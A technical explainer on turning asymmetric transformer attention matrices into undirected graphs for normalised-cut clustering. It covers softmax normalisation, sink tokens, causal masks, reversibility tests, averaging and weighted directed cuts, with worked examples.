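# Turning asymmetric attention matrices into undirected graphs for normalised cuts

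## Attention matrices and what a normalised cut requires

An attention matrix is a table of numbers inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. The network breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the matrix records how much each token draws on every other token when the network updates its internal description of the text. A graph is a set of points with weighted links between them. The normalised cut, a method from computer vision, splits a graph into groups so that links are strong within each group and weak between groups.

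A normalised cut can divide a text into groups of tokens that belong together, treating tokens as points and attention as links. The cut needs each link to have the same weight in both directions, but attention weights can differ by direction. For example, a pronoun may attend heavily to a name while the name gives the pronoun no weight. Anyone who wants to cut an attention graph must therefore first decide how to handle direction.

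### How a head produces its matrix

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Each token enters a layer of the network as a vector, and learned linear maps turn that vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token i should draw on token j, the network takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of coordinates in a key. Call the result the score s_ij. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into shares:

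A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every row of the attention matrix A is non-negative and sums to 1, so A is row-stochastic. The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row i.

An attention head is one such computation with its own learned maps. A layer runs several heads in parallel and joins their outputs, and a transformer stacks many layers. The original model used 8 heads per layer and stacks of 6 layers. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over everything it attends to, while separate heads can pick up different relations. Large language models now have hundreds or thousands of heads, each of which produces its own attention matrix for a given text.

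### Causal masks and sink tokens

A model that writes text one token at a time must not attend to later tokens during training. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to −∞ before the softmax so that its attention weight becomes zero. Token i can then attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so A is lower-triangular. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of A is always 1, 0, …, 0.

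A sink token is one that receives a large share of attention from almost every other token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) and traced the effect to the softmax. Each row has to sum to 1, so a token's attention must go somewhere even when nothing is relevant, and the first few tokens are visible to nearly all the others. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the opening tokens from the memory of Llama-2-13B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) exceeded 5,000. Keeping the first four tokens brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that their content hardly matters.

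A sink appears in the matrix as one heavy column. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes this as a "vertical" pattern, in which A_i1 is far larger than every other entry of row i.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt goes to the marker that opens the sequence. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so the head changes almost nothing when it attends there. For a head like this, a link to the opening marker means that the head was idle, which is a poor reason to put two tokens in the same group.

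Sinks also occur in models without a causal mask. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists separator tokens in the language model BERT and background patches in image models. It defines a sink as a token j whose column sum c_j = Σ_i A_ij, the total attention it receives, exceeds the average column sum by some large factor, such as 1,000. Because every row sums to 1, the average column sum is 1 and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, no token can therefore qualify as a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so short texts need a much lower factor.

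### The normalised cut

A weighted undirected graph gives each pair of points a weight w_ij = w_ji ≥ 0, and these weights form a symmetric matrix W. The degree d_i of a point is the sum of its weights, and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. For a set of points U, the cut is the total weight between U and the other points, and the volume vol(U) is the sum of the degrees in U.

The simplest way to split a graph is to minimise the cut, and it works badly. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that the empty set always wins, with a cut of zero. Even if both sides must contain something, the minimum tends to chip off a single loosely attached point. In 2000 Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, proposed dividing by volume instead:

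Ncut(U, rest) = cut / vol(U) + cut / vol(rest)

Each term is a cut ratio, the fraction of a group's total weight that crosses the boundary. All of a lone point's weight crosses the boundary unless the point links to itself, so its ratio is 1 however weak its links are. Shi and Malik also showed that Ncut equals 2 minus the sum of the within-group fractions, so, relative to volume, a partition that minimises the links between groups also maximises the links within them.

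Finding the best partition exactly is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large graphs. Shi and Malik got round this by turning the partition into a vector. Let b = vol(U)/vol(rest), and set y_i = 1 for points in U and y_i = −b for the others. Each link across the boundary then contributes (1 + b)² times its weight to yᵀ(D − W)y, links inside a group contribute nothing, and yᵀDy works out at (1 + b)vol(U). Dividing one by the other gives

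Ncut = yᵀ(D − W)y / yᵀDy

with the side condition that the degree-weighted sum Σ d_i y_i is zero. So far this is the same hard problem in new notation. The relaxation consists in letting y take any real values. The minimum is then the second-smallest eigenvalue λ of

(D − W)y = λDy

and the minimising y is its eigenvector. (The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value at every point, which splits nothing.) To recover a partition, one can divide the points by the sign of y. Shi and Malik tried a number of evenly spaced thresholds and kept the one with the lowest Ncut. For more than two groups, one can cut each part again, or take several eigenvectors and run a standard clustering method such as k-means on their entries.

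In a four-token example, a link of weight 4 joins tokens 1 and 2, another of weight 4 joins tokens 3 and 4, and a link of weight 1 joins tokens 2 and 3. The degrees of tokens 1 to 4 are then 4, 5, 5 and 4.

| Split | Cut | Volumes | Ncut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 9 and 9 | 0.22 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 4 | 4 and 14 | 1.29 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 9 | 9 and 9 | 2.00 |

The second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.2, with eigenvector (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1). Its signs separate {1, 2} from {3, 4}, the best split in the table. The eigenvalue is slightly below the true minimum Ncut of 0.22, and it cannot be higher because the relaxed problem allows more vectors. If a fifth token is attached to token 4 with weight 0.5, the plain minimum cut isolates the new token, since this removes only 0.5 of edge weight. But the Ncut of that split is 1.03, compared with 0.21 for separating {1, 2} from the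 rest.

The relaxation does not, in general, guarantee a cut close to the best one. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes ladder-shaped graphs of *n* points on which the unnormalised method cuts *n*/4 links, when cutting two would be enough. Von Luxburg attributes the approach's popularity to the stan­dard linear algebra problem it produces, which is easy to solve.

### Where a directed matrix breaks the method

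Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, treat an attention matrix A as a directed graph, with tokens as points and the entries of A as links between them. In this report, A_ij is the link from token i to token j, so each arrow runs from the token that attends to the token it attends to. Some papers reverse the arrows to follow the flow of information. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), for example, the first token has the maximal out-degree, whereas under the convention used here it has a high in-degree.

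Suppose unmasked attention over three tokens gives the rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Token 1 sends 0.9 of its attention to the other two tokens and receives 0.7 from them. The cut separating token 1 from the others therefore has weight 0.9 or 0.7, depending on whether we count the attention it sends or receives.

Degree also has two versions. A token's out-degree is its row sum, which the softmax fixes at 1 for every token, so the volume of a group measured by out-degree is the number of tokens in it. A token's in-degree is its column sum, which varies between tokens and here is 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0. For any group U, the weight going out minus the weight coming in equals the number of tokens in U minus the sum of their column sums. For token 1, the weight going out is 0.9 and the weight coming in is 0.7, and the difference of 0.2 equals 1 − 0.8.

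Asymmetry affects the eigenproblem more. Every out-degree is 1, so D is the identity matrix I, and replacing W with A gives (I − A)y = λy. Shi and Malik's argument relies on a theorem about symmetric matrices, which guarantees real eigenvalues and, after rescaling by the degrees, perpendicular eigenvectors. I − A is not symmetric, so the theorem guarantees neither. For the three tokens above, the eigenvalues of I − A are 0 and 1.35 ± 0.48i, where i is the square root of −1. Complex numbers have no order, so there is no second-smallest eigenvalue, and the entries of a complex eigenvector have no signs to split on.

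A causal mask makes the eigenvalues real, since the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, but the eigenvectors still need not correspond to a small cut. For example, if the masked rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the eigenvalues of I − A are 0, 0.7 and 0.8, which depend only on how much each token attends to itself. The eigenvector for 0.7 is (0, 1, 2). Its entries sum to 3, although the relaxation requires a sum of zero, and it is not perpendicular to the next eigenvector, (0, 0, 1).

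### What the groups should be good for

Cutting an attention graph is meant to produce groups of tokens that a reader can interpret, such as the words of one clause, or a name and the later phrases that refer to it. Shi and Malik warned that an image may have no single correct segmentation, and the same is surely true of a text. A low Ncut by itself is therefore weak evidence for a grouping, and outside checks are valuable.

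Levi, Herman and Rappoport (2018), in *Computing Word Classes Using Spectral Clustering*, ran such a check on a vocabulary of about 12,000 words. They sorted the words into 250 classes with a variant of the normalised cut and used the classes as input for labelling who did what to whom in a sentence. The classes did about as well as those from Brown clustering, a method built for language. Their measure of word similarity was also asymmetric, and they averaged its two directions before clustering. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the present problem because it symmetrises a language model's attention between data points whose true groups are known, then applies spectral clustering. This recovered the groups more accurately than the model's written answers did before fine-tuning. Attention can evidently carry group structure, though data points with known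 labels are an easier test than ordinary prose.

Groups are also harder to define when links are directed. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis (2013), in *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks*, found no agreed definition. Some methods look for dense links inside a group, while others look for patterns of flow that have no counterpart in an undirected graph. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis report that the most common practice is to ignore direction, which they consider unsatisfactory where direction carries meaning, as in citations between papers.

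Four kinds of method can handle the asymmetry of an attention matrix A. Averaging replaces A with (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, so two tokens have a strong link if either attends strongly to the other. Similarity methods link two tokens when they attend to the same tokens (AAᵀ) or receive attention from the same tokens (AᵀA). Random-walk methods treat each row of A as the probabilities of a walker's next step and look for groups that the walker seldom leaves. This agrees with an ordinary normalised cut when the walk is reversible, meaning that its long-run flow between any two tokens is equal in both directions. The fourth kind keeps the two directions separate. For example, *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) gives each token one place as a sender of attention and another as a receiver.

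## Where the asymmetry comes from

An attention matrix can be asymmetric for three reasons. The softmax divides each row by its own total, the scores may already differ by direction, and a causal mask removes one direction of every pair. Some of this asymmetry is no obstacle to a normalised cut because it can be removed exactly. Multiplying each row by the total it was divided by reverses the softmax's division, and some asymmetric scores can be corrected too. The asymmetry from a causal mask can't be removed this way, because the mask leaves no second direction to compare with the first.

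### Row normalisation

Suppose the scores are symmetric, so that s_ij = s_ji, and there is no mask. Then K_ij = exp(s_ij) is a symmetric matrix of positive weights, which is an ordinary undirected graph. Write Z_i = Σ_k K_ik for the total of row i. The softmax gives

A_ij = K_ij / Z_i and A_ji = K_ij / Z_j

The two entries share a numerator and differ only because the row totals differ. For example, let K have rows (5, 4, 1), (4, 11, 5) and (1, 5, 4), with totals 10, 20 and 10. Dividing each row by its total gives the rows of A, which are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.2, 0.55, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The entry from token 1 to token 2 is 4/10 = 0.4, while the entry from token 2 to token 1 is 4/20 = 0.2.

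Now let a walker follow the rows of A, and let the stationary distribution π be the long-run share of time spent on each token. The flow from i to j is then π_i A_ij, so the walk is reversible if

π_i A_ij = π_j A_ji for every i and j

Symmetric scores always satisfy this condition. If π_i = Z_i / Σ_k Z_k, the flow π_i A_ij equals K_ij / Σ_k Z_k, which is symmetric because K is. In the example, π is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and the flow between tokens 1 and 2 is 0.1 in each direction.

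Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* that reversibility restores the eigenvalue theory that asymmetry otherwise breaks. With D as the diagonal matrix of the totals Z_i, we have I − A = D⁻¹(D − K), so (I − A)y = λy is equivalent to Shi and Malik's equation (D − K)y = λDy. Its eigenvalues are real, and its second eigenvector approximates the best normalised cut of K. We can find K from A without the scores, up to a common factor, because A_ij / A_ji = Z_j / Z_i gives the ratios of the row totals.

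### Column biases

Some asymmetric scores are just as harmless. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, shows that a score of the usual kind splits uniquely into a term that depends on both tokens, a term for each token alone, and a constant. Absorbing the constant, we can write

s_ij = k_ij + a_i + b_j

The softmax cancels a_i because exp(a_i) multiplies both every entry of row i and the row's total. The term b_j remains and raises or lowers all of column j, so a large b_j makes token j a sink.

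If k is symmetric, the walk is still reversible. Dropping a_i, the attention matrix is A_ij = exp(k_ij + b_j) / Z_i, where the totals Z_i now include the biases. Multiply row i by exp(b_i) Z_i:

exp(b_i) Z_i A_ij = exp(k_ij + b_i + b_j)

The right-hand side is the same when i and j change places, so π_i is proportional to exp(b_i) Z_i.

Multiplying the first column of K by 10, which is equivalent to a bias of about 2.3, turns token 1 of the example into a sink. The rows of A become (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), (0.71, 0.20, 0.09) and (0.53, 0.26, 0.21). The attention weight from token 2 to token 1 is now almost ten times the weight from token 1 to token 2. Yet the stationary distribution is (0.88, 0.09, 0.03), so the flow between the two tokens is 0.064 in each direction. A sink of this kind makes an unmasked matrix look very asymmetric without making it irreversible. However, the sink still has 88%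 of the volume in the undirected graph of flows, so removing the direction does not remove the sink.

Removing the sink as well requires the raw scores. The biased scores k_ij + b_j and the symmetric scores k_ij + b_i + b_j give exactly the same attention matrix A, so a general bias towards token j cannot be distinguished from a strong mutual link between j and every other token using A alone. The raw scores differ in the two cases, since s_ij − s_ji equals b_j − b_i when they are biased and zero when they are symmetric.

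Column biases can also come from how a model encodes position. O'Desky describes ALiBi, a scheme that subtracts μ(i − j) from token i's score on an earlier token j, where μ is fixed for each head. This distance penalty is the same as adding −μi + μj to the score. The softmax cancels −μi, leaving a column bias, μj, that grows with position.

### Testing for reversibility

Kolmogorov's cycle test checks whether a walk is reversible without first finding π. It applies when the walker can get from any token to any other. The walk is reversible exactly when, for every closed loop, the product of the step probabilities is the same in both directions.

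The three-token matrix with complex eigenvalues from the previous section has rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The product of its weights around the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384, while the product around 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003. A random walker therefore tends to circulate in the first direction, and no rescaling of the rows can turn this matrix into an undirected graph. The sink example looks about as lopsided, but its two products are both 0.0034, so rescaling its rows can make it undirected.

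For unmasked attention the test becomes a sum of scores. Each row total appears once in each product and cancels, which leaves

s_12 + s_23 + s_31 = s_13 + s_32 + s_21

Every softmax weight is positive, so to test for reversibility it is enough to check the three-token loops that pass through token 1. Suppose these all balance, and let b_j = s_1j − s_j1. Rearranging the condition for the loop through tokens 1, i and j gives s_ij − s_ji = b_j − b_i, so subtracting b_j from each column j leaves a symmetric matrix. Unmasked softmax attention is therefore reversible only if its scores are a symmetric matrix plus a column bias.

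A trained head will rarely pass the test exactly, but the same algebra measures how far it is from passing. For each token j, the average of s_ij − s_ji over all i gives a bias, and these biases are the best least-squares fit to the score differences. The remainder is circulation, which a symmetric method must discard. The directed Laplacian does this by averaging the two flows π_i A_ij and π_j A_ji.

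### The geometric mean

There is also a way to symmetrise A that uses neither π nor the scores. Multiply the two directions and take the square root:

√(A_ij A_ji) = exp((s_ij + s_ji)/2) / √(Z_i Z_j)

The exponent is the symmetric part of the score. This result follows from writing out both softmax fractions and requires no assumption about symmetry.

When the walk is reversible, A_ji = π_i A_ij / π_j, and the geometric mean becomes √π_i A_ij / √π_j. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as A, and dividing each entry of its eigenvectors by the matching √π_i gives the eigenvectors of A, so using it does not change the relaxed cut. With symmetric scores, the geometric mean is K_ij / √(Z_i Z_j), the degree-normalised form of the graph K. A clustering routine that received this matrix as raw edge weights would divide by degrees a second time and in general solve a different problem.

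When the walk is irreversible, taking the geometric mean loses information. In the circulating example, the weights between tokens 1 and 2 are 0.8 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, and their geometric mean is 0.28. Swapping the weights gives the same result, so the mean doesn't show which direction was stronger. The mean also shrinks towards zero as the weaker link approaches zero, even if the other link is strong. This is useful for finding mutual attention but works badly for one-way links, such as a pronoun attending to an earlier name.

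### Asymmetric scores in trained models

Leaving position aside, a head's score is x_iᵀWx_j up to a constant factor, where x_i and x_j are the token vectors and the matrix W combines the query and key maps. W is the sum of a symmetric part, (W + Wᵀ)/2, and a skew part, (W − Wᵀ)/2. The skew part's contribution to the score changes sign when the two tokens swap places. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) proves that scores are symmetric for every input only if the skew part is zero. A transformer learns its query and key maps separately, so nothing in its design forces the skew part to be zero.

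In *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025), Saponati, Sager and colleagues traced the balance between the two parts to the training objective. When a model uses token j to predict token i, the training step adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to W. A bidirectional model, which fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, also uses i to predict j, so it adds a multiple of the transpose, x_j x_iᵀ. The two multiples are approximately equal, so the sum is nearly symmetric. An autoregressive model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so the second term never arises. Saponati and colleagues prove that this tends to give W more columns than rows with very large norms, a pattern they call column dominance.

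They used two scores to check the theory on dozens of pretrained models. The symmetry score compares the squared sizes of the symmetric and skew parts of W, and runs from 1 for a symmetric W to −1 for a purely skew one. The published formula has an extra factor of 2 that contradicts this range, so the figures below use the stated range. The directionality score compares rows and columns whose norms are far above average, and is −1 if all these outliers are columns. The table gives the median over each model's layers.

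| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | bidirectional | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | bidirectional | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | autoregressive | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | autoregressive | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | autoregressive | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | autoregressive | 0.03 | −0.17 |

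A symmetry score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part carries about 76% of the squared weight, and a score of zero means an even split, as in a large random matrix. The older bidirectional models are clearly more symmetric than the autoregressive ones, though ModernBERT is close to GPT-2. The evidence on directionality is less consistent. BERT-tiny has a lower directionality score than any autoregressive model in the published list, and LLaMA3-8B is listed twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

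Pretrained models differ in more than their training objective, so a controlled comparison is more persuasive. Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture with bidirectional and autoregressive objectives on three collections of text. The symmetry and directionality scores both began near zero. On every collection, symmetry then grew more under bidirectional training, and directionality grew more under autoregressive training.

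The dominant columns are in W and are not sink columns in A. Each column of W multiplies one coordinate of the attended token's vector. A token with an extreme value in that coordinate could receive high scores from many others and so become a sink, but the directionality score does not measure this.

O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 autoregressive models and found a bias towards symmetry there too. In each model, between 76% and 99% of heads were more symmetric than a random head would be on average. The scores in the table can still be low, because a head may exceed that baseline only slightly. Two of the models rotate queries and keys according to position. For these, O'Desky measured only the unrotated case, where the two tokens are at distance zero.

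Even symmetric scores don't necessarily measure similarity. O'Desky proves that the symmetric part of W in a typical head has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, and this held in all 9,512 heads. When two tokens share a feature along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, that feature lowers the score between them. The weights exp(s_ij) are always positive, so the normalised cut is still well defined, but it may group tokens with complementary features instead of similar ones.

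Weights describe what a head could do on any input. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) instead splits the scores that 1,776 heads produced on six short English texts into symmetric and skew parts. It divides the size of the skew part by that of the symmetric part, so a ratio below 1 means the symmetric part is larger. The median ratio was below 0.7 for three sizes of GPT-2, about 0.7 for BERT-base and 0.39 for Pythia-410M. Only 48 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 Large had a ratio above 1. By this measure, the autoregressive models are no less symmetric than BERT, contrary to what one would expect from their weights.

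The ratio is a poor guide to reversibility, however. Adding the same number to every score enlarges the symmetric part and leaves A unchanged, so the ratio falls. In a long text, a column bias on a single token contributes almost equally to both parts, which raises the ratio towards 1 even though the walk remains reversible.

Jamil and Kapadia also found that the skew part had a low effective rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns it contains), between 2.0 and 5.2 in GPT-2 and Pythia. The skew part of a pure column bias has entries (b_j − b_i)/2 and a rank of exactly 2. Much of the measured skewness could therefore be removable bias, but a single circulating pattern can also have rank 2, and the cycle test would distinguish between them.

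When Jamil and Kapadia deleted the skew part from every head of GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose from 14 to 985. Deleting the symmetric part instead raised it to 12,034. Some of the damage in the first case may come from weaker sinks, since deleting the skew part halves every column bias. Still, a graph built from symmetric scores alone leaves out something the model needs for prediction. For image generation, *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* (2026) reports that the symmetric part preserved the overall structure of objects while the skew part carried fine, irregular detail. This finding rests on a visual comparison of images and may not carry over to text.

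### The causal mask

A causal mask makes A lower triangular even when the scores are symmetric. Applying it to the original K, before the sink, gives the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.27, 0.73, 0) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). A walker on this graph can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token, so it ends up on token 1 and remains there, and the stationary distribution is (1, 0, 0).

Both checks for reversibility now pass trivially. The flow between any two different tokens is zero in each direction, and every loop contains a forbidden step, so its product is zero in both directions. In fact, Kolmogorov's test does not apply, because the walker cannot leave token 1. The geometric mean fails more visibly, because one of A_ij and A_ji is zero for every pair of different tokens, so the matrix is zero off the diagonal and the graph has no edges to cut.

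If the scores are symmetric, A and the row totals are still enough to recover K. In the example, the masked totals are 5, 15 and 10. Multiplying each row of A by its total gives the lower half of K, and reflecting it gives the rest. A alone is not enough, because the earlier method for recovering the totals compared A_ij with A_ji, and the mask removes one of them.

The other option is to compute the scores without the mask, as Jamil and Kapadia did before splitting them into two parts. They point out that the −∞ entries would otherwise swamp both parts. Removing the mask restores the geometric mean and makes the cycle test meaningful. But half of the scores are now for earlier tokens attending to later ones, and these scores never affected the model's predictions or its training loss. A large one may reflect a real relation between two tokens or be a by-product of weights learned for the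 opposite direction.

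## Averaging the two directions

The simplest way to remove direction from an attention matrix A is to give each pair of tokens the mean of its two weights:

S = (A + Aᵀ)/2

S is symmetric, so Shi and Malik's method applies to it without change. S also keeps the links between tokens when the attention matrix has a causal mask, whereas the geometric mean leaves none.

### What a cut of S measures

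For a group of tokens U, let out(U) be the attention that its members give to tokens outside the group, and in(U) the attention that they receive from outside. Each pair that straddles the boundary contributes half of each direction, so the cut is the mean of the two directed cuts:

cut(U) = (out(U) + in(U)) / 2

The degree of token i in S is half its row sum plus half its column sum. Every row of A sums to 1, which gives

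d_i = (1 + c_i) / 2

Tokens that receive more attention have higher degrees and so contribute more to the volume. A token with the average column sum of 1 has degree 1, and no token can have a degree below 1/2. A sink that receives an attention weight of 0.8 from each of 100 tokens has degree 40.5.

Write |U| for the number of tokens in the group and c(U) for the sum of their column sums. The cut ratio is then

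(out(U) + in(U)) / (|U| + c(U))

Here |U| is the total attention the group gives and c(U) is the total it receives, so the ratio is the share of this combined total that crosses the group's boundary. It lies between the outgoing share, out(U)/|U|, and the incoming share, in(U)/c(U).

Suppose four tokens have the attention rows (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0), (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3), where the zeros are tiny weights rounded down. The column sums are 1.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and the degrees in S are 1.3, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.9. Tokens 1 and 2 give 0.3 to the other two and receive 0.6 from them, so the cut between the pairs is the average, 0.45. The volumes are 2.15 and 1.85, and the Ncut is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. The next best split, which isolates token 4, has an Ncut of 0.86.

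### The case for averaging

The average S is the symmetric matrix closest to A in total squared error, because replacing A_ij and A_ji with their mean minimises the squared error for each pair. Two tokens are linked in S exactly when at least one attends to the other, whereas the similarity AAᵀ can link tokens that never attend to each other. The total attention within any group of tokens is the same in S as in A, so a group can still be defined as a set of tokens that attend to one another.

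Averaging the two directions takes about n² steps per head for n tokens, while computing a full set of eigenvectors takes about n³. The operation is also linear, so averaging the directions and then the heads gives the same graph as averaging the heads first.

With a causal mask, averaging loses almost no information. One of the two directions between any pair of tokens always has zero weight, so each link in S has exactly half its original weight. Doubling these weights and pointing each link from the later token to the earlier one restores A. The cut ignores direction, but anyone interpreting the groups can still recover it from the order of the text.

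Without a mask, averaging can lose real structure. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, proves that it removes circulation. For example, if three tokens each spread their attention evenly, every weight is 1/3. Adding 0.3 to the links 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 1 and subtracting 0.3 from the reverse links makes the weights about 0.63 one way round the loop and 0.03 the other way, but S stays the same. The row and column sums don't change either, so the cuts and volumes are the same for both attention matrices.

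The practical effect of this loss is less clear. AlMarri built features from averaged graphs for the 144 heads of a BERT model and used them to predict whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. On sentences from unfamiliar sources, the predictions had a correlation of 0.438 with the true labels. Predictions from four simple statistics per head, including mean asymmetry, reached 0.508. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, and AlMarri cautions that the lost direction may not be the cause of the difference.

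### Cutting the directed graph itself

Averaging the two directions is more than a convenience. In *Clustering by weighted cuts in directed graphs*, Meilă and Pentney (2007) defined the cut on the directed graph, and their derivation still led to the symmetric part of the matrix.

Their cut works for any non-negative matrix A, such as one recording links between web pages. D is the diagonal matrix of out-degrees. The user also chooses a positive volume weight T_i for each point, and T(U) is the sum of these weights over a group. (A further set of weights can rescale the rows of A, which amounts to changing A beforehand.) For a partition into K groups, the weighted cut is

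WCut = Σ_k out(U_k) / T(U_k)

The derivation begins with a vector x that is 1 for the members of a group U and 0 elsewhere. Then xᵀDx is all the weight that leaves the group's members, including links to one another, and xᵀAx is the part that stays inside. The difference is the outgoing cut:

out(U) = xᵀ(D − A)x

The volume is T(U) = xᵀTx, with T as a diagonal matrix. Now rescale x to y = T^(1/2)x / √T(U), which has length 1. The group's term in the weighted cut becomes

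out(U)/T(U) = yᵀBy, where B = T^(−1/2)(D − A)T^(−1/2)

No point belongs to two groups, so the vectors y for different groups are perpendicular.

B is still asymmetric, but yᵀBy is a number, so it equals its own transpose, yᵀBᵀy. Both equal yᵀHy, where H = (B + Bᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part of B. Replacing B with H in this expression is exact for every real vector y, because the skew part of B contributes zero.

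The approximation comes last. Instead of the vectors that describe real groups, allow any K perpendicular vectors of length 1. A standard theorem on symmetric matrices says that the smallest possible total of yᵀHy is then the sum of the K smallest eigenvalues of H. The vectors for real groups are among those allowed, so

WCut ≥ λ_1 + … + λ_K

This is Meilă and Pentney's lemma. Equality holds exactly when the eigenvectors are constant on each group after entry i is divided by √T_i. To find a partition, Meilă and Pentney group the points by their entries in these K rescaled eigenvectors, for instance with k-means. Shi and Malik's method for undirected graphs needs the same relaxation, so handling directed graphs adds no further approximation.

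The volume weights matter more. Setting the weights T equal to D gives a normalised cut in which a group's volume is its total out-degree, while setting every T_i to 1 gives the average cut, in which volume is the number of points. Weights can also come from the stationary distribution of a random walk, which leads to the directed Laplacian. Meilă and Pentney leave open which weights are best.

### Group size as volume

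For an attention matrix, the normalised and average versions are the same. D is the identity matrix, so both choices set T to the identity. B is then I − A, and its symmetric part is

H = I − S

The weighted cut of a group U is out(U) divided by the number of tokens in U. Adding the weighted cuts of the two groups in the example gives 0.3/2 + 0.6/2 = 0.45.

The comparison with an ordinary normalised cut of S is easiest to see from inside the groups. Let w(U) be the total attention within U, including what each token pays to itself. For K groups, the two objectives are

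ordinary Ncut of S = K − Σ_k w(U_k) / ((|U_k| + c(U_k))/2)

weighted cut of A = K − Σ_k w(U_k) / |U_k|

The numerators are the same, and only the degree term differs. In the example, tokens 1 and 2 keep 1.7 units of attention between them. This is 85% of their volume by group size but 79% of their volume in S, because token 1 receives so much attention. For tokens 3 and 4, the share rises from 70% to 76%. In the Ncut of S, a group with a member that receives a lot of attention therefore needs more internal attention to keep the same share.

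Meilă and Pentney point out that their matrix differs from the plain average unless in-degrees equal out-degrees. *Motif-Based Spectral Clustering of Weighted Directed Networks* (Underwood, Elliott and Cucuringu, 2020) cites them for clustering A + Aᵀ, but Meilă and Pentney used that as the baseline in their tests, and their own cut beat it each time. The degree term must account for the gap, since it is the only difference between the two.

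The direction of the arrows matters again here. For citations and web links, Meilă and Pentney transpose A first, because authority comes from incoming links. If we transpose an attention matrix and keep T = D, a group's volume is the attention it receives. A fourth option, the ratio cut, keeps the cut of S but divides it by group size.

| Method | Numerator for group U | Volume of U | Value in the example |
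|---|---|---|---|
| Ncut of S | mean of outgoing and incoming attention | mean of group size and attention received | 0.45 |
| Ratio cut of S | mean of outgoing and incoming attention | group size | 0.45 |
| Weighted cut of A | outgoing attention | group size | 0.45 |
| Weighted cut of Aᵀ, T = D | incoming attention | attention received | 0.44 |

An ordinary normalised cut can ignore its first eigenvector, which is constant and has eigenvalue 0. Without the degree term, this is no longer guaranteed, because I − S has a negative eigenvalue whenever the column sums are unequal. Let **1** be the all-ones vector. The entries of S add up to n, so **1**ᵀ(I − S)**1** = n − n = 0. If I − S had no negative eigenvalue, zero would be the minimum of xᵀ(I − S)x, and any vector that reaches the minimum, including **1**, would satisfy (I − S)x = 0. But entry i of (I − S)**1** is (1 − c_i)/2, which is zero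 only if c_i = 1, so **1** cannot satisfy this equation when the column sums are unequal. Meilă and Pentney make the related observation that the eigenvalues of H need not lie between 0 and 2, as those of a normalised Laplacian do.

In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of I − S is −0.03, and its eigenvector is about (1, 0.74, 0.66, 0.62). The largest entry is for token 1, which receives the most attention. The second eigenvalue is 0.46, and the signs of its eigenvector's entries separate tokens 1 and 2 from tokens 3 and 4. The two eigenvalues sum to 0.43, just below the true weighted cut of 0.45.

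The bound can be far looser. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first, the smallest eigenvalue is (1 − √100)/2 = −4.5 and the next is 1. The lemma then gives a lower bound of −3.5 on the weighted cut of two groups, which is useless because it holds for any cut. Software that discards the first eigenvector on the assumption that it is constant is also wrong here, since the method needs all K eigenvectors.

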